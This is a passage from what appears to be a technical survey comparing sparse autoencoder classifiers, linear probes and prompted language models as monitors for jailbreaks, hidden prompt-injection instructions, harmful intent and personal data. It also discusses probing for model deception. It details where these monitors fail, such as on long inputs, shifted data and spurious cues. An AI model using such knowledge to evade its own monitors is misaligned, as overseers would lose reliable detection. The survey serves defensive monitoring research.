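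| Mean-pooled linear probe | 6.18% | 1.05% | 13.7% | 99.1% |

The researchers write that one of their probes outperforms all the language models, but in their results Flash and Pro have lower error than every probe. The error bars are wide, so the safest reading is that the best probes and the two larger models perform about equally well.

The comparison somewhat favours the probes. The researchers trained each probe with 100 random seeds, kept the seed with the lowest validation error and chose its threshold to minimise the same weighted error. The prompted models gave yes-or-no answers, so they had no threshold to adjust. The researchers tried eight other prompts, but none produced both fewer false alarms and fewer missed attacks than the original.

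Long inputs caused the largest failures. The long harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, most of them code, and the long attacks hid a harmful request in similar material. Mean pooling failed almost completely on these attacks. The EMA probe, which had done well for Cunningham and colleagues, missed only 1.7% of long attacks but flagged 13.6% of long harmless prompts, because each extra token is another chance for a high score. The rolling-window probe takes an attention-weighted average over each ten-token window and uses the highest one. It kept both kinds of error low without any long prompts in training. Training on long prompts also worked, but it took 22 times as much compute. Max-pooled SAE latents could also flag too many long harmless prompts, and a test on short texts wouldn't reveal this.

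AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best, searched about 2,500 probe designs. The resulting probe has almost exactly the error rates of the base-rate example, so if 1 prompt in 10,000 were an attack, about 8% of its alarms would be correct. Flash and the rolling-window probe both miss 8.6% of short attacks. Flash flags 0.3% of harmless coding prompts and the rolling-window probe flags 0.7%, so at the same attack rate about 3% of Flash's alarms and 1.3% of the rolling-window probe's would be correct. The weighted errors of all three differ by at most 0.6 percentage points.

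The probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the prompted models, so the researchers also tested a cascade with two thresholds. It classifies a prompt as harmless if the probe's score is below the lower threshold and as an attack if the score is above the upper one, and a language model decides the cases in between. A cascade with Flash had a lower error than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. The error was lowest when about 8% of prompts went to Flash, though the error bars overlapped for most settings. Using Pro instead of Flash gave worse results at every cost.

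The relevant baseline for an SAE classifier used as a first filter is a probe designed for long inputs, tested both alone and in a cascade. The mean-pooled linear probe has more than twice the error of the best probes.

### Personal data at Rakuten

The strongest positive result for SAE classifiers in production comes from Goodfire's work with Rakuten. The task was to mark names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in English and Japanese messages, so that software could remove them before further processing. Because of privacy rules, Goodfire had to train on messages written by a language model. The test included real messages, which varied more in format and length and contained a different mix of personal data.

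Goodfire ran Llama 3.1 8B as a "sidecar" alongside Rakuten's own system and used it only to obtain activations. Goodfire trained an SAE with 32,768 latents on layer 12, using English and Japanese text. Every classifier in the study labels individual tokens, so the results can't be due to pooling, as they might be in studies that classify whole texts.

| Method | Input | What the labels train | Compared with the SAE probe |
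|---|---|---|---|
| SAE probe | latents | random forest | – |
| Raw-activation probe | activations from the same layer | XGBoost, or a random forest | much less robust on real messages |
| Attention probes | activations or latents | token weights and a linear output | lower recall on real messages |
| DeBERTa | text | a small fine-tuned language model | equal recall for exact matches, higher for partial ones |
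| Llama 3.1 8B as judge | text and instructions | nothing | F1 of 51%, against 96% |
| GPT-5 Mini and Claude Opus 4.1 as judges | text and instructions | nothing | comparable performance at 10 and 500 times the cost |

An exact match marks precisely the right tokens, and a partial match covers at least half of them.

The raw-activation baseline is well designed, since it uses the same model, layer and tokens as the SAE probe. Goodfire tried logistic regression, random forests and XGBoost on both inputs and kept the best classifier for each. Goodfire also reports results for a random forest on raw activations, so readers can compare the two inputs using the same kind of classifier.

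The decision trees in random forests and XGBoost may put raw activations at a disadvantage. A tree compares one input at a time with a cut-off, which suits latents because a single latent may fire on phone numbers. To approximate a direction that combines many raw coordinates, a tree needs many splits, which can easily fit quirks of the synthetic messages. If Goodfire chose XGBoost for its score on synthetic data, logistic regression might still have transferred better to real messages. The attention probes partly address this problem because they learn directions instead of splitting on coordinates. They transferred better than the other raw-activation probes but worse than the SAE probe, even after an extensive search over settings.

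The SAE may also have helped because it was trained on a lot of unlabelled text in Japanese, which Llama 3.1 8B doesn't officially support. On data like the training set, SAE probes beat raw-activation probes in Japanese and in the mixed-language setting, but not in English alone. If the Japanese text explains this, it is a real benefit of training an SAE, but it might not carry over to English tasks. The Japanese-only result is harder to interpret because it used a different version of Llama and a different SAE. Goodfire also suggests that its fairly small dictionary may have transferred better than the larger ones in earlier studies, and that SAEs may be better suited to labelling individual tokens than to classifying whole prompts.

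The comparisons with language models are mainly evidence about probes in general. The same Llama model scored 51% as a prompted judge and 96% with a probe on its activations, which shows that the activations contained information that the prompt didn't elicit. But the probe was trained on labelled examples while the judge was given none, and Goodfire notes that fine-tuning can succeed on this task.

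DeBERTa is the most important comparison for a buyer because it is considerably smaller than the sidecar and at least matched the SAE probe's recall. Goodfire acknowledges this but argues that one sidecar can serve many probes, while each new task needs another fine-tuned model or more training of the existing one. If running the sidecar costs 20 times as much as running one small classifier, it saves money only with more than 20 tasks. A probe on the deployed model's own activations, like Google's, avoids the cost of a sidecar.

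Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in the result. Its customer story, *How Rakuten secures reliable AI experiences for 44M+ monthly users*, promotes its Ember platform and claims "best-in-class recall", although DeBERTa had higher recall for partial matches. It also gives the cost saving as 15 to 500 times, compared with 10 to 500 on the research page. Rakuten did deploy the SAE probes, which is good evidence that they are practical to run. But a customer may choose a product for many reasons, and the deployment doesn't show that a well-tuned probe without an SAE would have done worse.

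### A specialist tool for dangerous proteins

A two-day hackathon project tested whether SAE classifiers built on protein design and folding models could distinguish proteins that help microbes cause disease from harmless ones. With related proteins kept from appearing in both the training and test sets, the best SAE classifier reached an AUROC of 0.817, compared with 0.763 for a probe on the same raw activations. Specialist detectors already exist in this field, and one of them, DTVF, has a published AUROC of 0.92.

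Both kinds of probe came fairly close to the specialist, but the project had only 275 proteins, 55 of them for testing. The uncertainty on the SAE classifier's score was 0.10, almost twice its lead over the raw-activation probe, and at most of the other layers tested the SAE classifier did worse than that probe. DTVF's score also comes from a different set of 1,152 proteins, so the scores don't show how far behind the probes were.

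### When to prefer a probe to a language model

Even some researchers who build probes think that a language model is usually the better choice for classifying text. It needs no labelled examples, and changing the policy only means rewriting the prompt. They make exceptions for four situations:

- Speed or cost rules out a second model, and the probe can use activations that the deployed model computes anyway.
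- The question is about the model itself, such as whether it is being deceptive or knows that it is being tested, and its own answer may not be trustworthy.
- The model has the relevant knowledge, but nobody can find a prompt that brings it out, while labelled examples can convey what the user wants.
- The model's stated confidence is a poor guide to how often it is right, and a probe gives better-calibrated scores.

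The Gemini study fits the first exception and the Llama judge at Rakuten fits the third. The second is the hardest to test against an outside comparator, because another language model has access only to the text the monitored model writes, and a deceptive model may write nothing suspicious. In all four situations, a linear probe or an attention probe on the raw activations can be used just as an SAE classifier can.

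## Comparisons on data unlike the training data

The messages a deployed monitor classifies rarely match its training data exactly. Attackers change their wording, users write in other languages, and developers often have to train on synthetic examples. Many researchers expected SAE classifiers to handle these differences better than linear probes, because a classifier that uses only a few meaningful latents should be less likely to rely on accidental cues.

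### What each test set can show

Smith and colleagues distinguish noise, spurious correlations and true signal, and each leaves a different pattern of scores:

| What the classifier learned | Training examples | New examples from the same source | Examples from a new source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | high | low | low |
| Spurious correlation | high | high | low |
| True signal | high | high | high |

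If a detector of harmful prompts scores 1.00 in training, 0.99 on new prompts from the same source and 0.85 on prompts from elsewhere, noise explains very little of the drop. Spurious correlations may explain the rest, but the prompts from elsewhere could also be harder to classify. Testing two classifiers on the shifted data helps, since both face the same prompts.

A shifted test set also reveals that a classifier relies on a cue only if the shift changes how that cue relates to the label. For example, a latent that separates harmful from harmless prompts by detecting question marks would still do well on French prompts if the harmless ones were also questions.

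A sparse classifier has fewer chances to pick up an accidental cue, but it also has fewer other cues to rely on when a good one fails. Suppose 25 independent signals are each half a standard deviation higher in harmful prompts. A linear probe that adds them up separates the classes by 2.5 standard deviations, which gives an AUROC of 0.96. A single latent that is 2.5 standard deviations higher in harmful prompts does equally well. If a change of language then removes five of the 25 signals, the probe's AUROC falls to 0.92. If it removes the latent's signal, the single-latent classifier's AUROC falls to 0.50.

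### Google DeepMind's test of harmful intent

In a March 2025 study, Smith and colleagues tested classifiers that read layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and had to detect prompts in which the user wants help with something harmful. They chose this task partly because they thought SAEs might have an advantage on it. A prompt kept its harmful label even if it tricked the model into answering.

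The shifted test set drew its prompts from different collections than the training set, including one of harmless prompts that sound toxic and that chat models often refuse by mistake. In both sets, the team put some harmful requests inside jailbreak templates and made others harmless by asking for something trivial, such as the number of words in the text. The training set used four templates and two trivial tasks, while the shifted test set used two other templates and two other tasks. There were 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples and 3,850 shifted examples.

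The linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and about 0.999 on the shifted ones. Single latents did worse, although the best one came close in some cases. Classifiers with up to 50 latents were nearly perfect on the validation prompts, but their AUROC fell more than the linear probe's on the shifted ones. The team had predicted that it would fall less. Two different ways of selecting latents gave similar results, so a bad selection rule probably wasn't the cause.

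Another possible cause was the SAE's original training text, which was formatted like user prompts but contained no replies from the chat model, so the SAE might have lacked latents for concepts specific to conversations. Fine-tuning the SAE on real chat data closed about half the gap to the linear probe, and retraining from scratch on chat data worked about equally well. Adding the classifiers' own training prompts to the fine-tuning data made no clear difference. Even linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions did worse than the ordinary linear probe on shifted data.

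The SAE may have helped raise the linear probe's score. Before training, the team inspected SAE latents to find accidental differences between the harmful and harmless prompts, such as closing brackets, and removed these differences. Otherwise, the linear probe might have learned them and done worse on new data.

### When the baseline is almost perfect

The linear probe in the DeepMind test scored 0.999, so an SAE classifier could improve on it by at most 0.001. The test could show that an SAE was unnecessary or harmful for this task, but it could hardly have shown that an SAE was better. A task on which the linear probe falls to 0.80 would have tested the original hope that SAEs would help more fairly.

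Probes can lose much of their lead over a classifier that uses only the words in a prompt when both are tested on data unlike the training data. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) trains probes on XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe prompts in which alarming words appear in both classes. Across four models, the probes score between 0.878 and 0.931 on XSTest but only between 0.669 and 0.840 on OR-Bench, which other people wrote in a different way. The word-only classifier falls from 0.728 to 0.640.

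Thresholds can transfer even worse than rankings. A threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic OR-Bench prompts, because the toxic OR-Bench prompts received lower scores overall. A comparison on shifted data should therefore report results at a threshold chosen beforehand, as well as AUROC. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* reports that probes also perform poorly on multi-turn conversations.

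### Why DeepMind moved away from SAEs

Smith and colleagues suggest four reasons why their sparse classifiers generalised poorly:

- Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, at least as the datasets define it.
- The SAE may represent the relevant concepts imprecisely.
- The dictionary may lack some of the relevant directions.
- The dictionary may represent spurious cues just as well as relevant ones.

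They suspect a mixture of these. Better training might fix imprecise or missing latents, but it would not help if the concept has no short description in terms of latents.

The team decided to deprioritise fundamental research on SAEs, though its own result alone would not have been enough reason to. Other groups had found SAEs disappointing for probing, for steering and for removing knowledge from models, and most of the successes against good baselines involved narrow or contrived tasks. SAEs also had known flaws, such as latents that fail to fire on many examples of the concept they seem to represent. The team reasoned that if SAEs were a large step forward, it should not be so hard to find tasks on which they beat simpler methods. It still expected them to be useful for debugging models and datasets, and did not argue that everyone should stop working on them. The decision is a judgement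 about research priorities and adds no experimental evidence of its own.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected that the experiment doesn't test how well an SAE breaks activations down into concepts. Even with perfect latents, a classifier restricted to a few of them might generalise no better than a linear probe. Marks thinks a fairer test would let people use their understanding of the latents to choose which ones the classifier may use. A member of the DeepMind team replied that harmful intent is a task people care about, so a large gap counts against SAEs whatever the cause. That reply is enough for someone choosing a detector, but it doesn't answer Marks's objection for someone judging the quality of the SAE's dictionary.

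### The "living room" latent

Kantamneni and colleagues ran a broader test, with eight shifted datasets of 300 test examples each:

- For three tasks that involve detecting a phrase in English text, they changed the language of the test texts.
- For three tasks about historical figures, such as whether a person was American, they altered how the names were written or substituted cartoon characters.
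- For grammaticality and logical entailment, they used existing test sets designed as extreme versions of the original tasks.

In one study, logistic regression on raw activations generalised better overall than the one SAE classifier tested. The SAE had 131,000 latents and an L0 of 114. The researchers chose it because its latents already had public descriptions, but SAEs with a higher L0 had scored better in their other experiments, so a better SAE might have narrowed the gap. They did not repeat this test on Llama.

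In one task, a single latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 on French text. To find out why, the researchers translated the phrase into 15 languages. The latent was most active on the English version and did not fire on the French one. Its description mentions living rooms and parlours but not this difference between languages. The latent was relevant to the task and easy to understand, but it was too narrow for the new data.

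The researchers also tested whether spurious latents caused the drop in performance on shifted data, in an experiment similar to the one Marks later asked for. For three of the tasks, they took the eight latents that best separated the classes, had a language model rank them by how relevant their descriptions were, and dropped the least relevant ones. Keeping only the top-ranked latent raised AUROC on shifted data by 0.024 for "living room" and by 0.052 for entailment. These gains were much smaller than the losses caused by the shift. For the third task, identifying politicians, they concluded that the classifier needed all eight latents.

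The descriptions were also a poor guide to which latents would transfer. In the "living room" task, the language model ranked a latent for laboratory equipment last, but that latent had the highest AUROC of the eight on the French text, at 0.648. The researchers did not find out why.

### Translated and encoded prompts at Anthropic

Bricken and colleagues found the opposite in 2024. They translated one of their synthetic sets of biology prompts into languages such as Korean and Hebrew, and converted it into encodings such as base64. On these prompts, the SAE classifier had an AUROC of 0.96 and the classifier on raw activations had 0.90, a larger gap than on the original prompts. The raw-activation classifier also classified a harmless question about pneumonia differently when it was written in texting shorthand, while the SAE classifier did not.

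Max-pooling and the lack of an attention probe may explain part of the SAE's lead here too, but they don't obviously explain why the lead grew after translation.

The SAE's training data may matter more. This SAE was trained on a mix of 90% biology text, so it probably had unusually detailed latents for the topic. Kantamneni and colleagues used a public SAE with no such specialisation. The DeepMind team's chat fine-tuning also suggests that unlabelled text from the right domain improves generalisation. If so, the gain is real, but the raw-activation classifier did not use the same text. One fairer baseline would use that text to estimate the covariance matrix for a whitened difference-in-means vector.

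The two tasks also differ in which latents must still respond after translation. The "living room" latent responded to an English phrase, whereas a prompt about pathogens can activate many latents, some of which may respond to the topic in any language. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) identifies latents that fire more often on toxic than on clean text in 13 languages. It finds that some are shared across languages and that some found in English work surprisingly well in others. Gallifant and colleagues trained SAE classifiers on English toxicity data and tested them in Chinese, French, Spanish and Russian. F1 scores were moderately lower than with training in the target language. Unlike a classifier that depends on one English latent, a regression on the whole dictionary can use latents that respond across languages.

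Evidence is mixed for classifiers trained on synthetic text and tested on real text. Raw activations did slightly better than SAE features on Anthropic's human-written prompts with the larger model, but SAE features did better in Goodfire's work for Rakuten. Each result comes from a single dataset, so neither is a good guide to which would do better on another.

In the Anthropic report, the researchers also tested whether latents protect against spurious cues. They wrote three endings that activate the academic-formatting latent, which the SAE classifier treated as a sign of harmlessness, and attached each to 300 harmful prompts. Both the SAE classifier and the raw-activation classifier rated almost all 900 prompts as harmless. Both had learned the same spurious correlation from the training data, and using latents as inputs had not prevented it.

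### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Fomin tested generalisation on about 105,000 prompts from 17 datasets of attacks and ordinary requests. Six datasets contain only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so a classifier can often predict the label by identifying the dataset. Fomin trained on 16 datasets, tested on the remaining one, and repeated this until every dataset had served as the test set.

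On Llama 3.1 8B, a linear probe's AUROC was 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation, where training and test prompts come from the same datasets. When whole datasets were left out of training, it fell to 0.912, while the SAE classifier scored 0.838. The SAE was at layer 27 and the linear probe at layer 31, but a linear probe at layer 27 did about as well as the one at layer 31, so the difference in layers doesn't explain the gap.

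Accuracy on the left-out datasets varied between models:

| Model | Linear probe | SAE classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.8% | 74.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83.0% | 81.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.3% | 76.2% |

Much of the gap on the smaller Llama model comes from the largest of the 17 datasets, which consists mostly of instructions hidden in emails, code and tables. The linear probe classified 63% of it correctly, and the SAE classifier 26%. The SAE classifier was ahead on nine of the 17 datasets, usually by a little. If each dataset counts equally, the linear probe leads by 4.2 points, or by 2.1 without the largest dataset.

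Fomin takes the Gemma result as evidence that the linear probe's advantage is not universal. But the result compares accuracies, which depend on the threshold. Fomin reports an AUROC of 0.920 for Gemma with datasets left out, slightly above the 0.912 for Llama 3.1 8B. If the Gemma figure belongs to the linear probe, as the Llama figure does, then the probe ranked prompts well but its threshold suited the new datasets badly. The SAE classifier's higher accuracy could then come more from a threshold that happened to suit those datasets than from a better ranking.

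Fomin also trained classifiers to identify which dataset a prompt came from. At layer 27, classifiers reached 96.6% accuracy on SAE latents and 86.4% on raw activations. The SAE therefore made it easier to learn the kind of cue that fails on new data. Part of the difference may come from the SAE's size, since the classifier could choose from 131,072 latents but only 4,096 raw coordinates.

To find the latents responsible, Fomin measured how much of each latent's weight remains when a dataset is left out of training:

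$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of latent $j$ in the classifier trained on all the datasets, and $w_j^{(-i)}$ is its weight when dataset $i$ is left out. If leaving out one dataset cuts a latent's weight from 2.0 to 0.06, $r_j$ is at most 0.03, and the latent was useful almost entirely because of that dataset. Fomin calls a latent a shortcut if $r_j$ is below 0.5. Of the 50 latents with the largest weights, 28% were shortcuts on Llama 3.1 8B and 44% on Gemma. Other reasonable cut-offs would give figures from 14% to 56%.

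Removing these latents barely helped. On Llama, it changed AUROC by 0.001, apparently because other latents carried the same information. On Gemma, it raised accuracy by 0.7 points. The test differed slightly from the one Marks proposed, because a formula chose the latents instead of a person. Still, the results suggest that deleting a short list of bad latents won't fix a classifier when many other latents carry the same cue.

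### Whether better latents would generalise

A sparse autoencoder may have the right latents for a task even when selecting on the training data doesn't find them. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) tested whether latents in Gemma 2 can be used to distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones. They selected latents on 2,000 questions about short passages. On new questions of the same type, the best single latents were about 80% accurate and linear probes about 90%.

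Both methods performed inconsistently on other types of question. Both did well on equations with known or missing variables. A few latents did well on questions about celebrities, where the linear probe did badly, but failed on yes-or-no questions. The dictionary did contain good latents for some of these types, but searching on the original questions had not found them. Combining several latents improved accuracy on the original type but did not beat the best single latent on the others. Someone with labels from the new domain could pick the better latents, but could also train a new linear probe on those labels.

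Training the SAE differently may help a little. In *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026) argue that SAEs learn overly narrow latents when features often occur together. A latent for words beginning with S, for instance, may end up covering only the short ones. To break up such patterns, they replaced a random 30% of the words or word pieces in the SAE's training text with an ellipsis. On Kantamneni and colleagues' eight shifted datasets, this improved average AUROC by 1.5% for the small model Pythia-160M and by 2.4% for Gemma 2 2B. Linear probes on raw activations still scored higher. The SAEs had an L0 of only 20, which probably hurt their performance.

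*Stop Probing, Start Coding* examines what a perfect dictionary could achieve, using artificial activations built from known concepts. In a simple version of the test, the label depends on concept A, which appears in training only together with concept B, so a classifier can succeed in training by detecting B. The test data pair A with C instead, so detecting B no longer works.

A classifier using the true dictionary and an iterative search for the best sparse code was right about 97% of the time on the new combinations, whether there were 50 concepts or 10,000. The original argument for sparse features holds in this setting. But the label here depends on a single concept with its own direction in the dictionary, and harmful intent may have no such direction.

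Latents from trained SAEs had no consistent advantage over raw activations on the same test. Replacing the SAE's encoder with the iterative search while keeping its dictionary made little difference, so the dictionary was the main problem. An older dictionary learning method did better with up to 500 concepts, reaching 92% accuracy compared with 83% for a linear probe. With many more concepts, its dictionaries got worse and it was less accurate than the linear probe.

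## Separating what the autoencoder adds from what the residual stream carries

An SAE's encoder computes $z$ from $h$ by a fixed rule, so two texts with the same activation always have the same latents. If $I(y;h)$ is the information that the activation carries about a label $y$, it follows that

$$I(y;z) \le I(y;h)$$

The same inequality holds for the reconstruction $\hat h$ and the error $e$, because both are also functions of $h$. If an SAE classifier beats a linear probe, the SAE has only made the evidence in $h$ easier to use.

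The inequality applies only when both classifiers read the same tokens, and it treats each text separately, with an encoder that is already trained. The encoder's weights were trained on a huge amount of other text, so they can reflect regularities that a few hundred labelled emails would never reveal.

### A two-layer network with a frozen first layer

One common objection to SAE classifiers is that latents are roughly linear in $h$, so a classifier on latents can express only a subset of linear probes. This is wrong, because it ignores the activation function. Written out in full, the score of an SAE classifier that reads one token is

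$$s = c + \sum_i v_i\, f(w_i^\top h + b_i)$$

where $w_i$ is latent $i$'s row of the encoder matrix. This is also the formula for a neural network with one hidden layer. In an ordinary multilayer perceptron, the labels train $w_i$, $b_i$ and $v_i$. In an SAE classifier, SAE training has already set $w_i$ and $b_i$ without labels, and the labels train only $v_i$ and $c$. *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013) notes that a network that keeps only its $k$ largest values is linear once it has selected them. But different texts select different latents, so the function as a whole is not linear.

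For example, suppose two coordinates represent three concepts, with the directions (1, 0) for A, (0, 1) for B and (0.71, 0.71) for C. Exactly one concept is on in each text, at a strength between 0.5 and 1, and the classifier has to detect C. The best linear probe adds the two coordinates. It gives a weak C, at (0.35, 0.35), a score of 0.71 and a strong A, at (1, 0), a score of 1, so it wrongly ranks the A text above the C text. If A and B are equally common and all strengths are equally likely, the probe's AUROC is 0.88.

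A TopK encoder with K = 1 and one latent for each concept classifies every text correctly. The weak C gives the latents for A, B and C values of 0.35, 0.35 and 0.5, so only C's latent stays on. The strong A gives them 1, 0 and 0.71, so only A's does. C's latent has an AUROC of 1.0, though the encoder has no information that the linear probe lacked.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* describes this as the difference between concepts that are linearly represented and concepts that are linearly accessible. It considers a model with a million concepts, of which 100 are on at once. Ignoring constant factors, a nonlinear method needs about 920 dimensions to recover which concepts are on and how strongly, while a linear method needs about 20,000. A typical residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, enough for only the nonlinear method. These estimates are for recovering every concept at once. A monitor usually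 needs just one, which may be why linear probes do so well in practice.

### Controls for the nonlinearity

In the three-concept example, a multilayer perceptron trained on $h$ could match the SAE by computing the smaller of the two coordinates, which is above zero only when C is on. If a perceptron matches an SAE classifier on a real task where a linear probe does worse, the task needed a nonlinear classifier but not an SAE.

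*Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) has a good design for this control. It compares a perceptron with three hidden layers against logistic regression, difference-in-means and linear discriminant analysis, all on the same balanced splits. It picks one layer of the language model for each probe by validation AUROC and uses that layer for every test set.

If the perceptron fails to close the gap, the result is harder to interpret, because the perceptron has to learn its first layer from labelled examples. With few examples, it may overfit even if the right function is nonlinear. Kantamneni and colleagues used perceptrons with 16, 32 or 64 units in each hidden layer. On Gemma 2 9B, a first layer of 64 units has about 230,000 weights. The encoder of an SAE with 16,384 latents has almost 60 million, all learned without labels.

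*When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) reports that, on features from language models, linear probes made 69 of 72 possible calibrated detections, perceptrons with one hidden layer made 53, and another kind of nonlinear classifier made 46. The extra flexibility added more random error than it removed. An SAE classifier might therefore beat both a linear probe and a perceptron because its nonlinear layer is ready-made, regardless of what the latents mean. Comparing it with a classifier built on a frozen layer of random directions, in the spirit of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), would help test this.

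Another control keeps the encoder's matrix but removes its activation function. At a single token, a weighted sum of the values $w_i^\top h + b_i$ is a weighted sum of the coordinates of $h$ plus a constant, so a logistic regression on these values is a linear probe on $h$. If it uses the same latents and the same penalty as the SAE classifier, any difference between the two classifiers comes from the activation function.

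The available results suggest that the activation function often doesn't help. Tillman and Mossing point out that their TopK rule destroys information, since it sets almost every value to zero. On film reviews, a classifier on the last token's values before TopK was competitive with a linear probe on raw activations. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) also tested skipping the activation function, on image classification, and found that it improved accuracy for the SAEs that had become very sparse during training. Neither study tested tasks known to need a nonlinear classifier, where the activation function would be most likely to help.

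### Six probes on the same data

To find out where an SAE classifier gains or loses accuracy, a researcher can train six linear classifiers on the same data splits. Each classifier gets its own penalty search because $e$ usually has much smaller values than $h$. The AUROCs in the following example are invented.

| Input | Invented AUROC |
|---|---|
| Raw activation $h$ | 0.920 |
| Reconstruction $\hat h$ | 0.890 |
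| Error $e$ | 0.870 |
| All latents $z$ | 0.915 |
| 16 selected latents $z_{16}$ | 0.880 |
| All latents and the error, $(z, e)$ | 0.930 |

If $A(\cdot)$ is the AUROC for a given input, three differences describe what happens between the raw activation and the 16 latents:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{information lost in reconstruction} &= A(h) - A(\hat h) = 0.030\\
\text{gain from the new basis} &= A(z) - A(\hat h) = 0.025\\
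\text{cost of sparsity} &= A(z) - A(z_{16}) = 0.035
\end{aligned}$$

"Information" here means what a linear probe can use. The SAE discards some useful information but makes up for most of the loss by representing the rest in a better form. Limiting the classifier to 16 latents then causes a further loss. Researchers who compared only $A(h)$ and $A(z)$ would find a difference of 0.005 and might conclude that the SAE does almost nothing.

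Because $\hat h$ is a weighted sum of the latents plus a constant, every linear probe on $\hat h$ is also a linear classifier on $z$. Without a penalty on either, the classifier on $z$ can therefore fit the training data at least as well. It can also fit many other functions, since it has 16,384 weights instead of about 3,500. This flexibility can improve or worsen performance on test data, so the gain from the new basis can be negative. An L1 penalty can also give the latents an advantage if only a few of them are useful for the task.

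The classifier on $(z, e)$ is the most direct test of whether the SAE adds anything to $h$. Since $h = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec} + e$, this classifier can reproduce any linear probe on $h$ and can also use the latents individually. In the example it scores 0.930, which is 0.010 higher than the probe on $h$. If a perceptron on $h$ matched that score, a nonlinear function of $h$ would be enough to explain the gain.

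### Why the differences need not add up

The three changes of −0.030, +0.025 and −0.035 take the score from 0.920 to exactly 0.880. Such changes always add up to the total difference because the intermediate scores cancel, so the exact sum doesn't mean that the SAE classifier consists of three separate effects of those sizes.

The size of an effect can depend on which inputs the classifier has when the researcher measures it. In the example, removing the error from the raw activation lowers $A$ by $A(h) - A(\hat h) = 0.030$. Removing it from a classifier that also has the latents lowers $A$ by half as much, $A(z,e) - A(z) = 0.015$. Both differences are reasonable measures of what the error contributes.

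The scores for the two parts of $h$ don't sum to the score for $h$ itself. Measured above guessing, the reconstruction scores 0.39, the error $e$ scores 0.37, and the whole activation scores 0.42. This happens when both parts contain much of the same evidence. If a spam email's advertising tone affects many directions in the residual stream, the SAE can miss half of them and a classifier can still detect spam well from either part. A high score for $e$ therefore doesn't prove that the SAE has lost the concept.

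Each difference also depends on two trained classifiers and a limited test set, so a small one may be due to chance.

### Reconstructions on familiar and unfamiliar prompts

The DeepMind team measured the loss from reconstruction directly in its work on harmful prompts. Smith and colleagues trained linear probes on $\hat h$ and reported how far their AUROC fell below that of the probe on $h$:

| SAE | Training prompts | New prompts from the same sources | Prompts from other sources |
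|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

On familiar kinds of prompt, the reconstruction seems to keep nearly everything. On prompts from other sources, the loss is about 27 times as large for Gemma Scope and 16 times as large after fine-tuning. The probe on $h$ scored about 0.999 on those prompts, so the probe on Gemma Scope's reconstructions scored about 0.95. It put roughly one pair in 20 in the wrong order, compared with about one in 1,000 for the probe on $h$.

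The loss on familiar prompts may be small because the test is easy. If several cues separate those prompts almost perfectly, the SAE can discard some cues without visibly affecting accuracy until the remaining ones stop working. Alternatively, the SAE may reconstruct unfamiliar prompts badly, so that $\hat h$ shifts in ways absent from the probe's training data. Training a new probe on reconstructions of labelled prompts from the other sources would help distinguish these explanations. If the new probe recovered the lost accuracy, the reconstructions would still contain the evidence, and the original probe would have learned a direction that doesn't transfer.

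Fine-tuning reduced the loss on shifted prompts by 0.009, or about a fifth, but it closed about half the gap between the sparse classifiers and the linear probe. It may therefore have helped more by concentrating the evidence in fewer latents than by keeping more of it. This reading is tentative because the team reported no uncertainty for the losses and suspected that its setup was noisy.

A probe on $\hat h$ is useful for testing the SAE, but it isn't an SAE classifier in the usual sense, since it uses neither the separate latents nor their labels. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) uses it this way, averaging reconstructions over all the tokens of a text and training logistic regressions on the averages for four text-classification datasets.

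### What reconstruction error doesn't measure

SAE developers usually report how closely $\hat h$ matches $h$, but this number can't replace the probes. If two directions vary equally across emails and only one of them indicates spam, an SAE that drops the useful direction has the same squared error as one that drops the other. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) proves more generally that two SAEs can have equal reconstruction error and equal sparsity even though each preserves some linear prediction better than the other does.

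Deshpande then trained SAEs with an added penalty on differences between the predictions of linear regressions fitted to $h$ and to $\hat h$. On GPT-2 small, this reduced those differences by 10.6% to 11.4% without worsening the reconstruction error. The penalty clearly helped for around two thirds of randomly chosen prediction targets and clearly hurt for about a tenth. A standard SAE therefore loses more usable information than it has to for its size and sparsity.

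The same change did not improve sparse classifiers. In one pair of SAEs for the small model Pythia-160M, classifiers restricted to five latents had an AUROC about 0.004 lower with the added penalty than without it. An SAE can keep information in its reconstruction without concentrating it in a few latents, so the performance lost to reconstruction and the performance lost to sparsity need to be measured separately.

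Rotating an autoencoder's latents can change how well a single latent classifies without changing the reconstruction. Suppose one latent is two standard deviations higher in spam and another is pure noise, so their AUROCs are 0.92 and 0.50. Rotating this pair by 45 degrees spreads the signal evenly over two new latents with AUROCs of 0.84 each. If the decoder rotates too, the reconstruction stays the same and a classifier on both latents still reaches 0.92, but a classifier restricted to one latent loses 0.08. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) makes this argument for linear autoencoders and notes that it doesn't show that fine-tuning an SAE rotates its latents in practice.

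Using very few latents can greatly reduce a probe's accuracy. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) reports an overall probe accuracy of 0.954 for one SAE on the residual stream, compared with 0.869 using the best five latents and 0.768 using only the best one. A linear probe can therefore be more accurate than a single latent even if the full dictionary has lost very little information.

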